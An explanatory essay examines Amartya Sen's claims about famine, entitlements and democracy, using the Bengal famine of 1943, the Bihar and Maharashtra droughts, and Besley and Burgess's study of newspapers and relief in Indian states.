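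The obvious repair is to define entitlement as the food a person can actually obtain, rather than the food he or she can lawfully obtain. Osmani comes close to this when he answers the critic E. Kula, who blamed most famines on war and political turmoil. Osmani writes that if war keeps food out of a person's hands, the person's entitlement to it vanishes, however high his or her income. This definition covers sieges and could cover looting, but it gives up the legal meaning that Sen's point about Bengal's well-stocked shops depended on. It also does little to guide relief, because cash is useless where an army lets no food through, and armed men can steal whatever people buy.

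### What survives

Sen's claim that Bengal had more food in 1943 than in a year without famine is no longer reliable, but the weaker claim that the shortage did not make mass death unavoidable is better supported. Daoud, who concludes that Bengal had at most a mild shortage, compares 1943 with earlier years. The 1928 crop was enough to feed the province for 45 weeks and the 1936 crop for 44, and nobody died of starvation in either year. The Famine Inquiry Commission's figure for 1943 was 43 weeks, or about 49 with rice left from earlier harvests. Heavy crop losses to the fungus would undermine this comparison, but they would not explain why labourers died at much higher rates than peasants. An investigator would still have to ask what food each group could obtain.

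A fall in supply and a failure of policy can both contribute to the same famine. The economist Michael Ellman, whose work Ó Gráda summarises, separates famines in which most deaths were unavoidable from those in which different policies could have prevented most deaths. He put the Soviet famine of 1946–47 in the preventable group, although the 1946 harvest was a sixth smaller than the already poor harvest of 1945. About 1.2 million people died. Most or all of them could have lived if the government had taken less grain from the farms and stopped exporting it.

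## Why should elections and a free press prevent famine?

A government that acts early can usually prevent mass deaths in a food crisis, whether the crisis began with a failed harvest or a collapse in wages. Sen's political claim is about what makes a government act. *Poverty and Famines*, published in 1981, did not deal with democracy. Soon after it came out, Sen learned how many people had died in China's famine of 1958 to 1961, and he began to compare it with India's record since independence in 1947.

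### How the wording changed

In December 1982 Sen published an early version of the political argument in *How Is India Doing?*, an essay in The New York Review of Books. If even a fraction of China's famine deaths had occurred in India, he wrote, there would have been a storm in the newspapers and turmoil in parliament, and the government would almost certainly have had to resign. He argued that India's political system allowed hunger that attracted no attention but not famine, which "cannot happen quietly".

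This claim was about one country, and Sen gradually extended it to the world. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Dreze and Sen observed that many African countries that had responded well to the threat of famine had relatively accountable governments. In a 1990 lecture, published as *Public Action to Remedy Hunger* (1991), Sen went further and said there was "hardly any case" of famine in an independent democracy with an uncensored press.

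By 1999, Sen allowed no exceptions to his claim that democracy prevents famine. In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, he wrote that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an "independent and democratic country with a relatively free press". In *Development as Freedom*, he shortened this to no famine in a "functioning democracy". The shorter version became famous, though it leaves readers to decide which democracies count as functioning.

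### What the press does and what elections do

If a famine can begin with lost wages, a jump in the price of rice or a flood at planting time, no single statistic will give reliable warning of it. In the 1980s the FAO's early-warning system mainly tracked national food supplies, which are a poor guide to whether labourers or herders can afford to eat. A reporter who finds people starving in a remote district can raise the alarm without knowing the cause. Sen (1987), in *Africa and India*, called an active press perhaps the best early warning system a country can have.

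Journalists can also report what officials hide. An official whose district is starving may fear punishment and report that all is well, and the government then acts on false figures. As China's famine approached its peak, the leadership believed the country had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. A free press makes such deception harder, though it can also raise false alarms. Daniel (2005), in *Sen on famines and democracy*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, recalls that Senegal once had to return aid and apologise to donors because media reports had wrongly convinced the government that famine was coming.

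Elections, opposition parties and newspaper criticism give rulers a reason to stop a famine by making it politically damaging for them. Sen argued that without this pressure, the government faces no consequences when the public suffers. Knowing about a famine does not give rulers a reason to act, because they do not go hungry themselves and some of them can make money from it. Daniel points out that officials who control grain supplies can profit from rising prices. If they wait until people are dying on television, donors will send cash, which is easier to steal than rice.

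The victims' own votes are seldom enough to remove a government. Famines normally affect much less than a tenth of the population, as Lawrence Hamilton notes in *Amartya Sen said no democracy, with a free press, has ever had major famines*, an extract from his book on Sen. Suppose a government won the last election with 56 percent of the vote, and a tenth of the electorate, with the same political loyalties as everyone else, is now starving. If all the government's supporters in that tenth switch to the opposition, the government still has 50.4 percent. A famine will usually bring down a government only if people who are not hungry are also angry about it. Newspapers and opposition politicians therefore have to persuade well-fed voters that the government could have prevented the deaths. If most voters do not care about the starving group, elections will not protect it.

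Information and political pressure depend on each other. A government that fears losing office cannot respond to a famine it has not heard about, and one that knows about a famine can ignore it if nobody can punish the government for doing so. The press provides both information and pressure, because the opposition reads the same reports as the government. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003) makes this point in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*. He also thinks that newspapers can help where politics is far from pluralistic, citing Nigeria in 1973–74, when press coverage helped bring relief to the drought-stricken north. His evidence is thin, a single passage from a Nigerian newspaper.

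### The Statesman and the Bengal famine

Bengal's government chose not to apply its Famine Code in 1943. *Food and Freedom* (Sen 1987) argued that the Code had lacked a "political triggering mechanism". After independence, Indian governments used much the same relief methods, but opposition parties and newspapers could now force them to start in time.

During the war, the colonial authorities could keep the famine out of public debate. They withheld the full details of the damage to the province until January 1943, because the information would have been useful to the Japanese. They also censored or closed newspapers that supported the Quit India independence movement, and fined or imprisoned their editors. Hamilton writes that British-owned papers stayed silent voluntarily as part of the war effort.

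Although The Statesman, an influential Calcutta newspaper, was also British-owned, its editor, Ian Stephens, eventually published photographs of the starving, and in mid-October the paper ran a series of campaigning editorials. In a memoir quoted by the journalist Amit Roy, Sen writes that a resolution for government intervention followed within days and official relief within weeks. By then the famine had lasted nine months and killed more than a million people. According to Sen, it was only after Stephens's reports that Parliament in London had to discuss the famine and the British press demanded an end to it.

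The authorities probably learned little from The Statesman's coverage. The governor of Bengal had already explained to the viceroy why he was not using the Famine Code, and the British government had been turning down Indian requests for ships. The coverage made a difference by informing other people. Bengalis had no vote in British elections, but members of Parliament answered to voters who could read about the famine in British newspapers. The episode is therefore better evidence for the effect of political pressure than for the role of the press in informing the government, and part of that pressure came from voters in Britain.

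It is also only one episode, and the fact that relief followed the coverage does not prove that the coverage caused it. Sen refers readers to Stephens's own memoirs for the story, but Stephens, as the paper's editor, was not a neutral judge of its influence. In any case, the relief came late, and the death rate kept rising until December.

### Why Sen thinks prevention is easy

Political pressure saves lives only if the government can respond. Sen thinks even poor governments can, because a famine threatens a small part of the population, and one that earned little to begin with. If 10 percent of the people are at risk, more than in most famines, they normally earn at most about 3 percent of national income and eat no more than 4 or 5 percent of the food. Replacing everything they earn would therefore cost around 3 percent of national income. Most of them still have some income, so the true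 cost is lower. Daniel suggests it could be as little as 1.5 percent.

Relief through paid work also needs less administration than handing out food. If the government offers a basic wage to anyone who turns up, people who are not desperate mostly stay away, so officials do not have to decide who is poor enough to qualify. Workers can keep living at home and looking after their farms, and traders bring in much of the food. Sen acknowledged that people too ill or disabled to work need other help.

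Relief is harder for a weak state to afford. If a government collects a tenth of national income in taxes, relief costing 3 percent of national income would take 30 percent of its revenue. It also cannot pay wages to people it cannot reach, which is often a problem in a war. Daniel would replace Sen's slogan with the statement that a government that cares about its population and controls its territory has no excuse for a famine. This version separates a government's willingness to act from its ability to do so. It also applies to dictatorships, since a dictator who wanted to prevent a famine could use the same methods.

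### What would count against the claim?

The absence of famines in democracies is weak evidence that democracy prevents them. Democracies tend to be richer than other countries, and rich countries rarely have famines under any kind of government. War is another possible explanation. Sen linked famines in seven African countries, including Ethiopia, Sudan and Mozambique, directly to military conflict, and noted that wars also tend to restrict the press. War could therefore make censorship and famine occur together even if censorship did nothing to cause famine.

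The most useful evidence therefore comes from poor democracies at peace, and Sen's examples are India, Botswana and Zimbabwe. Abundant food does not explain India's success in avoiding famine. In 1983 its food supply averaged 2,115 calories per person a day, and 17 of the 33 sub-Saharan countries in Sen's comparison had more, including Ethiopia and Sudan. But independence changed much in India besides its elections and press, and a country can also avoid famine by luck.

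Suppose a poor, peaceful country has a 2 percent chance of famine each year, whoever governs it. It would get through 35 years without a famine about half the time, and three such countries would all do so about one time in eight. A few decades without famine in a few democracies are therefore weak evidence that democracy prevents famine, unless those countries came close to one and their governments prevented it. Daniel adds that Kenya, in his view the only African country to have avoided famine entirely since independence, was not a democracy for much of that time. This suggests that there are other ways to avoid famine, though it does not contradict Sen, who never claimed that every dictatorship has famines.

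The word "functioning" could make Sen's claim impossible to refute, because his defenders could answer any famine in a democracy by saying that the democracy cannot have been functioning. Daniel suspected that the claim had been set up this way when he found Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe among Sen's 1999 examples. He argued that the country qualified by a loose standard, because Mugabe could not have stayed in power against the people's will and the newspapers would have reported a famine. The philosopher Chris Bertram pointed out in a comment on the post that Sen's book also referred to a functioning "multiparty" democracy, and concluded that Sen had simply been wrong about Zimbabwe.

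*Democracy as a Universal Value* sets a stricter standard for democracy, requiring respect for election results, civil liberties, uncensored news and a fair chance for each side to present its case. Many countries that hold elections would fail this test. The standard narrows the claim that democracy prevents famine without making it circular, because an observer can apply it before a crisis begins. "Famine" needs a strict definition too. Myhrvold-Hanssen complains that Sen never formally defined it, which makes it possible to call a crisis a famine in a dictatorship and a food shortage in a democracy.

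A fair test would define "functioning democracy" and "famine" in advance. A country would count as a functioning democracy if, before the crisis, its government could lose an election, opposition parties could operate legally and newspapers were free to report starvation. A famine would be a crisis in which excess mortality passed a stated number. With those definitions, Sen's argument contains four claims that evidence could contradict.

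| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Functioning democracies never have famines | One clear case in territory that the government controls |
| Democracy makes famine less likely | Equally severe shocks kill as many people in poor democracies as in equally poor dictatorships |
| A free press gives governments early warning | Governments usually know about starvation before newspapers report it |
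| Elections and criticism make inaction costly | Governments that let people starve stay in power as often as those that act, and relief comes no faster where the press is stronger |

Myhrvold-Hanssen reads Sen as claiming that elections and a free press are sufficient to prevent famine. One famine in a functioning democracy would refute that claim, but not the weaker claim that they make famine less likely, just as one vaccinated patient who falls ill does not show that the vaccine is useless. Sen did write that a democratic government facing critics and elections "cannot help but make such an effort", but an effort to prevent famine can still fail.

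The first row includes the condition about territory because no government can deliver relief to an area held by an enemy army. But a government fighting some of its own citizens could cut off their food and then blame the famine on its lack of control, so cases from civil wars should be checked separately to establish who stopped the food.

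## Why did two Indian droughts, in Bihar and Maharashtra, end differently?

The best Indian tests of Sen's argument are the crises that came close to famine, such as Bihar's in 1966–67 and Maharashtra's in 1972–73. Each state had around 50 million people, and drought cut its grain harvest to about half that of an earlier, normal year. Both had elections, opposition parties, a free press and the same inherited rules for relief. Dreze (1988), in *Famine Prevention in India*, argued that the real success was Maharashtra, where relief reached far more of the people who needed it, though many foreign commentators had praised the relief effort in Bihar.

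### The Famine Codes

In nineteenth-century India, drought usually led to famine by stopping work in the fields. Labourers lost their wages, often while other districts had plenty of grain. Baird Smith, who reported on the famine of 1860–61, called India's famines "rather famines of work than of food", which is close to Sen's account. A government commission came to the same view in 1880 and recommended Famine Codes, sets of instructions that each province adapted to local conditions.

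The Famine Codes required officials to watch for signs of distress, such as failed crops, rising prices, unusual migration and sales of possessions. When enough signs appeared, officials had to declare a famine and open public works, which paid a bare living wage in cash to anyone who turned up. People who could not work received free grain or meals. Once the hungry had money, merchants were supposed to bring in food on the new railways.

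The commission wanted to help everyone in need at the lowest possible cost. Officials had earlier offered relief only at distant sites, or only to people who would live in a poorhouse or work camp. Both conditions kept out people who needed help, because many would not leave home until they were dangerously weak. Offering hard work at low pay close to home discouraged better-off people from applying, with less risk to the hungry.

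Relief workers could still die if their pay was too low. In the famines of 1896–97 and 1899–1900, they earned so little that many grew weaker and caught diseases. The government also refused to ban grain exports or arrange imports, although crops had failed across most of the country.

After 1900, India had few famines until Bengal's in 1943, even though Indians could not vote out their rulers. This fits poorly with Sen's claim, quoted by Myhrvold-Hanssen, that Indian famines "disappeared suddenly" with multiparty democracy and a free press. Official figures show that grain output per head fell by nearly 30 percent between the decade to 1906 and the decade to 1946, so more food does not explain why famines became rare. Maharatna (1992), in *The Demography of Indian Famines*, credits better relief, along with better transport and a more varied economy. Independent India renamed the Famine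 Codes the Scarcity Manuals and dropped the colonial ban on interfering in the grain trade.

### Bihar, 1966–67

India's harvest failed two years in a row, each time falling nearly 20 percent below the average of the previous five years. Bihar, one of the poorest states, grew 3.6 million tonnes of grain in 1966–67, compared with 7.4 million in a normal year. In five districts the harvest was less than 30 percent of normal.

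The government had almost no grain in reserve and relied on imports, mostly American food aid. Dreze calculates that even with these imports, the grain available per person in Bihar fell by about 30 percent. His figures leave out private stocks and smuggled grain, but surveys of what people ate also show a steep fall. In May 1967, nutrition researchers found that labourers' families in the worst-hit villages were eating 1,210 calories per person a day, compared with 2,280 in the least affected villages. Cultivators were eating 1,840, compared with 2,660. Doctors elsewhere studied 49 patients with famine oedema, a swelling of the body caused by hunger. Only four of them owned any land, and five died in hospital.

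The number of deaths in Bihar as a whole is much less certain. A new sample survey of births and deaths showed no noticeable rise in the death rate. A second survey put the rate about 20 percent above the Indian average, although Bihar had been below the average three years earlier. In the official registers, the death rate was 33 percent higher in 1967 than in 1968.

Myhrvold-Hanssen considers the death registers probably the most reliable source. He argues that Bihar suffered a famine by Sen's own descriptions of famine, which makes it a counterexample to Sen's claim. But Maharatna found that about three-quarters of Bihar's deaths were never registered, and that officials kept changing the population figure they used to calculate the death rate. Registered deaths fell from 247,000 in 1966 to 193,000 in 1967, while the published rate rose.

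Infant mortality is a better guide, because officials calculated it only from registered births and registered infant deaths. In 1967, it was only 1 percent above its earlier trend for Bihar as a whole, but 28 percent above trend in Gaya and 31 percent above in Palamau, two badly hit districts. It was below trend in most northern districts, where harvests were better. The crisis therefore probably killed people in the south, but nobody can say how many. This evidence does not prove that a famine occurred under a democracy in Bihar, and it is not good evidence that India prevented one.

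Bihar's state government did not declare a famine until 20 April 1967, about two months before the monsoon, when rain makes relief works very hard to run. Dreze judged that conditions had met the official test for famine by late February at the latest, when rice cost more than twice its 1965 price. In one survey, people most often named November, December and January as the hard months, before large-scale relief had begun.

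Dreze blames the delay entirely on politics, above all the general election of February 1967 and quarrels between the state and central governments. The Congress party, which had governed Bihar since independence, lost power there after the vote, and a coalition of its opponents declared the famine. The election may therefore have delayed relief at first and then helped to bring it about. A government facing voters may prefer not to declare a famine, because doing so obliges it to spend money and admit that the situation is serious.

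The authorities acknowledged 2,353 allegations of starvation deaths across India, almost half of them in Bihar. At one point the government accepted 217 as genuine, then reclassified them as suicides by "voluntary starvation". Such allegations helped push the government into action, according to Dreze, but they also gave officials a reason to dispute the cause of each death.

When relief came, it was mainly a daily meal for children and for pregnant or nursing mothers, not the public works that the Codes prescribed. The aid agencies CARE and UNICEF organised the meals with the government and reached an average of 2.8 million people between January and June 1967. Public works employed an average of 442,000 people over the same months, less than 1 percent of the population. Dreze found that hardship eased as relief expanded, so the meals probably saved many lives. But the programme depended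 on American grain arriving on time, and the closure of the Suez Canal in 1967 threatened the supply.

Private merchants could have brought in more food, but the government had banned them from carrying grain between states. It wanted to buy grain itself where harvests were good and send it where they were poor. Dreze thinks the ban probably made the crisis worse. In August 1967, coarse rice cost more than four times as much in Bihar as in the northern state of Haryana. Merchants would have had a strong incentive to move rice to Bihar, even in a year when food was short across India.

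### Maharashtra, 1970–73

Maharashtra had three droughts in a row. In 1972–73 its cereal harvest was 47 percent of what it had been five years earlier, and in the district of Bhir it was 17 percent. Less than a tenth of the state's cropped land had irrigation. Farmers who had used up their savings in the first two droughts joined the labourers looking for work.

At the peak in May 1973, nearly 5 million people in Maharashtra were on relief works, building roads, digging irrigation works and breaking stones. In Bhir, more than a third of the rural population attended. Relative to population, the state's average attendance from January to June was nearly eight times that of Bihar in the same months of 1967. The pay was very low, at about 1.90 rupees a day, which bought slightly less than a kilo of the staple cereals. A couple who both worked every day could have bought just under 60 kilos a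 month.

The government also promised subsidised grain through nearly 30,000 shops. The official ration was 12 kilos per person a month, but in 1973 the shops supplied an average of 3.8. Relief continued anyway, because the works paid in cash and people could buy food on the open market.

Much of that food was brought in illegally. The government had again banned private grain trade between states, but high prices in Maharashtra drew in smugglers. Senior officials in Bombay, the state capital, quietly approved, and many officials in charge of districts openly encouraged the trade, partly because they feared food riots. One told Dreze that he had seized a trainload of government grain bound for another state and unloaded it in his own district.

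Dreze estimated the scale of the smuggling by comparing recorded grain supplies with consumption. Recorded harvests and government deliveries came to roughly 90 kilos of grain per person for the year, but a national household survey found that people ate about 140 kilos of cereals. Over the whole state, the difference was about 2.5 million tonnes, more than the government had moved. Such surveys tend to overstate what people eat, especially when families report their usual meals in a bad year, so smuggling probably accounts for most of the difference but not all.

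The state still had less food than usual, but the shortage did not fall only on the poor. The household survey gives cereal consumption in the rural parts of the ten worst-hit districts, in kilos per person a month:

| Households | 1967–68 | 1972–73 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cultivators | 15.6 | 12.8 | −18% |
| Small cultivators | 13.4 | 11.1 | −17% |
| Farm labourers | 14.5 | 11.5 | −21% |
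| Industrial workers | 13.2 | 12.0 | −9% |
| All households | 14.0 | 11.7 | −16% |

These figures come from only about 400 households in each period, but smaller village studies in western India also show people cutting back. Farmers who had lost their crops had to buy grain at high prices, and they ate less rather than sell their land or animals. Relief wages meanwhile let labourers compete for the food that was left. Sen's model of cash relief predicts this result. The sharing worked because the shortage was moderate. Dreze warns that cash could not have shared out a shortfall of 30 or 50 percent this way, and that the same percentage cut hurts a labourer more than a landowner.

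Medical surveys also suggest that Maharashtra did better. In the worst-hit parts of Bihar, 38 percent of the young children examined had no visible sign of malnutrition, compared with 69 percent in the worst-hit parts of Maharashtra. The samples were small, with 87 children in Bihar and 151 in Maharashtra, and the Maharashtra researchers chose theirs from the families of people employed on relief works, who already had some income.

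### How people got the work

Relief work took time to reach everyone who wanted it. One report from 1972 claimed that the government was providing barely a quarter of the jobs people wanted, and in most of the villages in another study, there was not enough work for everyone who wanted it until October. Most of the officials, aid workers and villagers whom Dreze later questioned thought that by 1973 the promise of work for all had been kept, apart from short delays.

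In Maharashtra, labourers pressed hard for relief works. They stopped officials' jeeps, surrounded local government offices and sent their village heads to higher authorities. Women were often the most outspoken. Local politicians joined in because they could win credit by getting works approved for a village. Members of the state legislature asked 696 questions about the drought in 1973 alone, and newspapers reported on it regularly. District officials, many of them young and ambitious, also saw a chance to build their reputations.

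The sociologist Sujata Patel, in *Empowerment, Co-option and Domination*, describes how the protests became organised. In 1971, students, academics, activists and opposition parties formed a committee to demand drought relief and a wider programme of rural development. Groups connected with it mobilised the rural poor. They demanded double wages, an eight-hour day, Sundays off, equal pay for women and an end to the use of contractors. They also wanted work to begin within five kilometres of home whenever 50 people requested it.

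Under this pressure, the state introduced its Employment Guarantee Scheme in 1972 and made it law later in the decade. The scheme gave rural people a legal right to work on demand, and the state funded it partly by taxing urban professionals. The right continued after the drought, so labourers no longer had to wait for officials to declare an emergency. Patel argues that landowners came to support the scheme because it also benefited them. They secured a rule allowing a third of its money to go to improvements on private land, and the western districts, where the dominant landowning caste was strongest, received a larger share of the projects.

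The monsoon ended Maharashtra's drought in the second half of 1973, before Indira Gandhi's government declared the Emergency in 1975, jailed opponents and censored the press. The protests, newspaper reports and questions in the legislature therefore all took place under ordinary democratic rules, though some accounts wrongly place the crisis during the Emergency. The Emergency did affect the employment scheme, because the groups that had been organising labourers had to stop, and some of their leaders went to prison. The groups resumed their work when the Emergency ended in 1977.

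### How many people died in Maharashtra?

Dreze thought that mortality in Maharashtra had risen little, if at all. But Maharatna estimated the number of extra deaths in two ways and concluded that it was substantial.

The simpler method compares 1973 with the years on either side. The sample survey gave a death rate of 13.6 per 1,000 in 1973, against an average of 12.2 for 1972 and 1974. In a population of 50.4 million, the difference is about 70,000 deaths. This is probably too low, because 1972 was also a drought year.

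The other method uses the official registers, which were far more complete in Maharashtra than in Bihar. If the trend of 1966–71 had continued, the registered death rate would have been 9.5 per 1,000 in 1972 and 8.8 in 1973. The actual rates were 9.9 and 10.5. The two gaps add up to 2.1 per 1,000, or about 108,000 deaths. Raising this by 23 percent to allow for unregistered deaths gives roughly 133,000.

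Both results rest on small differences between uncertain rates. The survey's rural death rate had risen from 13.9 to 15.5 between 1968 and 1969, before the three droughts began, so a rise of 1.4 could partly be chance. But the survey and the registers both show a rise in 1973, and the pattern of deaths fits a food crisis. Deaths increased most among infants, and cholera, dysentery and diarrhoea caused a larger share than usual. Infants may also have suffered because so many of their mothers were away at relief works. Monthly deaths peaked in September 1973, after the rains had returned, and earlier Indian famines had also peaked after the rains.

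These estimates weaken the case that Maharashtra was a success, but they do not refute it. The higher one exceeds 100,000 deaths, the World Peace Foundation's minimum for a "great famine". But a death rate of 13.6 per 1,000 a year is about 0.4 per 10,000 a day, a fifth of the modern IPC threshold for famine. Bengal, with a population only a fifth larger, lost some three million people in 1943. Maharashtra had a severe food crisis in which many people died, but most of those at risk survived.

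It is harder to explain why deaths rose more in the wetter east, where harvests were better, than in the dry districts. In the dry districts, an average of nearly 11 percent of people were on relief works, and the death rate was 10 percent above trend. In the east, only about 3 percent were on relief works, and the death rate was 25 percent above trend. Relief may have protected the dry districts while officials overlooked hungry people in the east. Or people from the dry districts may have moved east in search of work and died there, as they had in nineteenth-century famines. Dreze found little sign of long-distance migration, but Maharatna points out that the evidence against it comes from a few very small studies.

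### Democracy, administration, money or trade?

Both states had the same constitution, so democratic institutions alone cannot explain why Maharashtra did better. Bihar had the harder task because its crisis came when harvests had failed almost everywhere in India, whereas traders could bring grain to Maharashtra from surplus states such as Punjab. But the price of rice in Haryana shows that Bihar could have had more food if the government had not banned merchants from bringing it in. Maharashtra's officials ignored a similar ban, and its labourers had wages to spend on the grain that arrived.

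Money also mattered, since Maharashtra was one of India's richer states and Bihar the poorest. Maharashtra's relief cost about 1.5 billion rupees in the year to June 1973, the price of roughly a million tonnes of grain, and the central government paid part of this. Small countries cannot share the cost in this way. According to Dreze, Maharashtra's crop failures were far worse than those that led to famine in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, in the same years. Part of India's advantage over the Sahelian countries therefore came from its size rather than its form of government.

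Maharashtra's administration was more willing than Bihar's to open public works even before the protests of the early 1970s. In 1966, at the peak of a drought much milder than Bihar's, it employed about 500,000 people, more than Bihar did on average in the worst months of 1967. The protests cannot have created this readiness, but they may explain why the works later grew to ten times that size.

Dreze gives politics a large role because officials had to answer to newspapers, opposition parties and the labourers themselves. His evidence shows that this pressure was strong in Maharashtra, but he did not measure whether it was weaker in Bihar, where opponents also accused the government of letting people starve. One difference is that Maharashtra's protesters made a specific demand for work. An official can dispute whether a man died of hunger or illness, but it is harder to deny that 50 people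 are outside his office asking for work.

The Famine Codes reduced famine before India had democracy, so good administration can do much to prevent famine without elections. But Bengal's government could ignore its Code in 1943 and stay in office. Democracy made that harder, though Bihar's leaders still found reasons to wait. Officials following the Codes could also miss a crisis that did not begin with a drought. That may be why relief failed in the north-eastern state of Assam in 1974–75, a year after Maharashtra's drought ended.

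## Do governments give more relief where more people read newspapers?

Bihar and Maharashtra alone cannot show how much newspapers and elections matter. Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, compared India's sixteen main states over 35 years and found that state governments responded more strongly to poor harvests and floods where newspapers sold more copies per person. This supports Sen's account of what makes a government act, although the extra relief was small and the study did not count deaths.

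### Why an ambitious politician would help

In Besley and Burgess's model, most voters cannot see a politician's efforts. Fewer than half of the citizens are vulnerable to disasters such as drought, and each disaster hits only some of them. An altruistic politician always helps the victims, a selfish one never does, and an opportunist helps only if it improves his chances of re-election. Voters do not know which kind they have elected, but they know a politician who has helped is not selfish. Vulnerable voters who learn of the help therefore vote to keep him, hoping he is an altruist who will help again. If the three kinds are equally common and every opportunist helps, news of relief raises the chance that he is an altruist from a third to a half.

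Disaster victims can see relief for themselves or learn of it from the media, but vulnerable people whom the disaster spared can learn of it only from the media. Newspapers can therefore help victims gain support from people who escaped this drought but fear the next one.

The remaining citizens vote on ideology, and the politician cannot be sure how many of them will support him. He wins if

γσ[βp + (1 − β)q] + (1 − γ)v > ½

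Here γ is the vulnerable share of the population, σ is the turnout among vulnerable people, and β is the share of them whom the disaster hits. A share p of those hit learn of the relief, as do a smaller share q of those spared. The politician's share of the ideological vote is v.

An opportunistic incumbent weighs the extra chance of winning against the effort of helping. Besley and Burgess show that he helps more if there are more vulnerable people, if a larger share of them vote, if the media reach more people, or if he has a smaller advantage over his challenger. If he is certain to win or lose, he does nothing.

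A simple special case, which is not in the article but satisfies its assumptions, gives an idea of how much the media could matter:

e = (m + βd)²

In this formula, e is the politician's effort, m is the reach of the media, β is the share of vulnerable people the disaster hits, and d is how much victims see for themselves. If β = 0.2 and d = 0.3, effort is 0.56², or about 0.31, when m = 0.5, and 0.16², or about 0.03, when m = 0.1. For the same disaster and the same election, the politician does about a twelfth as much in the second case because so few people would hear about the effort.

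If the disaster were twice as large, with β = 0.4, effort would rise by 0.07 where media reach is wide and by 0.02 where it is narrow. Besley and Burgess looked for this stronger reaction in the Indian data, but their general assumptions do not guarantee it. Under those assumptions, effort can also rise in a straight line with m + βd, so that newspapers increase relief in every year without making it more sensitive to a disaster.

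### Sixteen states, 1958–1992

The study measures state governments' responses by the grain they distributed through ration shops and their spending on calamity relief, both per person. Grain distribution rose when harvests fell, and relief spending rose with flood damage, but neither responded to the other shock. Besley and Burgess therefore paired each measure with the shock it responded to.

Newspapers sold an average of about 5 copies a day per 100 people, ranging from fewer than 2 in Orissa to 15 in Kerala. Maharashtra averaged nearly 12 and Bihar 2, which fits the idea that Bihar's government was under less pressure from the press.

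In simplified form, the regression is

relief = state effect + year effect + a × shock + b × circulation + c × (shock × circulation) + other factors

The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as climate, and the year effect removes events that affected all of India. This leaves the question of whether relief grew more in states where circulation grew more. The number b shows whether wider circulation goes with more relief in general, while c, which is closer to Sen's argument, shows whether it goes with a stronger reaction to a shock.

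Wider newspaper circulation did go with more relief in general. According to the article, a 1 percent rise in circulation goes with 2.4 percent more ration-shop grain and 5.5 percent more relief spending, but its tables imply effects roughly a tenth as large. Average circulation was 0.053 copies per person, so a 1 percent rise is 0.00053 copies. At the estimated 97 kilos of grain per copy, that is about 0.05 kilos, or 0.26 percent of the average 19.8 kilos. The same calculation for relief spending gives 0.7 percent. Besley and Burgess probably meant a 10 percent rise in circulation.

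Governments also responded more to bad harvests where newspaper circulation was higher. Besley and Burgess report that a 10 percent fall in grain production raised ration-shop distribution by 1 percent in states with median circulation and by 2.28 percent in states at the 75th percentile.

These are small amounts of food. The average state grew 218 kilos of grain per person a year, so a 10 percent fall is a loss of about 22 kilos. The extra food distributed comes to about 0.2 kilos per person in a state with median newspaper circulation and 0.45 kilos in one at the 75th percentile. If all the larger amount had gone to the poorest tenth of the population, each person in that group would have received 4.5 kilos, or about eleven days of Maharashtra's official ration in 1973.

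Even the 1 percent figure may be too high. In the main regression, governments' estimated response to a bad harvest disappears below about 4.3 newspaper copies per 100 people, and nine of the sixteen states averaged less than that. The estimate is too imprecise to show that governments in those states did nothing, but it is inconsistent with a clear response at the median.

The results mostly reflect ordinary variation in harvests, and a government might do far more in a catastrophe. Neither measure separates out the wages paid on public works, which were the main form of relief in Maharashtra. The measures also don't show who received the help or how many lives it saved. All sixteen states belonged to one democracy with a mostly free press, so the study cannot show what happens under dictatorship or censorship.

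State income had no detectable effect on either measure, which suggests that a state did not become more generous simply by growing richer. Lasting gaps in wealth, such as the one between Maharashtra and Bihar, could still matter, because the state effects absorb them.

The figures stop in 1992, and Indian relief has changed since then. In *India*, an article for The Hindu, Dreze (2016) recalled droughts in which public works often employed more than 100,000 people in a single district. By 2016 India had permanent public support programmes that governments could expand in a drought, but Dreze complained that they were carrying on with "business as usual".

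### Did newspapers cause the extra relief?

A better-educated or better-organised public might both buy more newspapers and demand more relief. Besley and Burgess tried to rule this out by separating newspapers by language. Only papers in languages other than English and Hindi were associated with more relief or a stronger government response to shocks. These papers were more likely to cover local events, and vulnerable people were more likely to be able to read them. If education were the cause, English and Hindi papers should have shown the same pattern.

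But Hindi papers made up most of the circulation in Bihar, Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and Haryana, so they were the local press there. The result could mean that newspapers made little difference across much of northern India, including some of its poorest states.

Besley and Burgess also used newspaper ownership to test whether circulation itself increases relief. They expected readers to distrust papers that politicians could influence. Circulation was lower where political parties owned more of the titles, and higher where societies and associations owned more. If ownership affects relief only through circulation, researchers can estimate the effect from the part of circulation that ownership predicts, leaving out the part that might come from education or wealth. With this method, called instrumental variables, the estimated effect of newspapers on ration-shop grain was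 more than three times as large as before.

Besley and Burgess think that errors in the circulation figures had hidden part of the effect. But ownership may be too weak a predictor of circulation to give a reliable estimate. A common rule of thumb is that a predictor should score at least 10 on a standard test of strength, and their scores were 5.7 and 5.9. Ownership could also be linked to relief in other ways, for instance if party newspapers closed while a state's politics were changing. Estimates based on different kinds of ownership were consistent with each other, but they would also be consistent if they all shared the same bias.

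The results may look more certain than they are. Conditions in a state carry over from one year to the next, so 35 years of figures from Kerala contain less information than 35 unrelated cases. Besley and Burgess do not mention a correction for this. Burgess and Besley (2010) released the data under the article's title, so other researchers can check how much a correction would change the results.

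The Indian data also cannot separate the effects Sen expects newspapers to have by informing the government about hunger and by making it politically risky to neglect. In the model, newspapers matter because they inform voters, but relief would also rise with circulation if ministers were learning about crop failures from newspapers.

An experiment in Delhi came closer to separating the effect of information from that of pressure, though it concerned slums rather than famine. *Public Information is an Incentive for Politicians* (Banerjee, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2021) studied councillors in 240 of the city's wards. Slum dwellers mostly worried about sanitation, but councillors spent 54 percent of their local funds on roads and only 16 percent on sanitation. In 2010 the researchers told 168 randomly chosen councillors that a leading newspaper would publish a report card on their performance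 just before the 2012 election.

In wards with many slums, these councillors shifted their spending towards what slum dwellers wanted by 0.65 standard deviations, or about two-thirds of the typical spread between councillors. The researchers also gave some councillors private reports on problems with the toilets and rubbish collection points in their slums, which they could fix before the election. Sanitation did not improve. Councillors in the study thus responded to the prospect of publicity but not to information alone. But a minister may know much less about starvation in a remote district than a councillor knows about local toilets, so early warning from newspapers could still matter in a famine.

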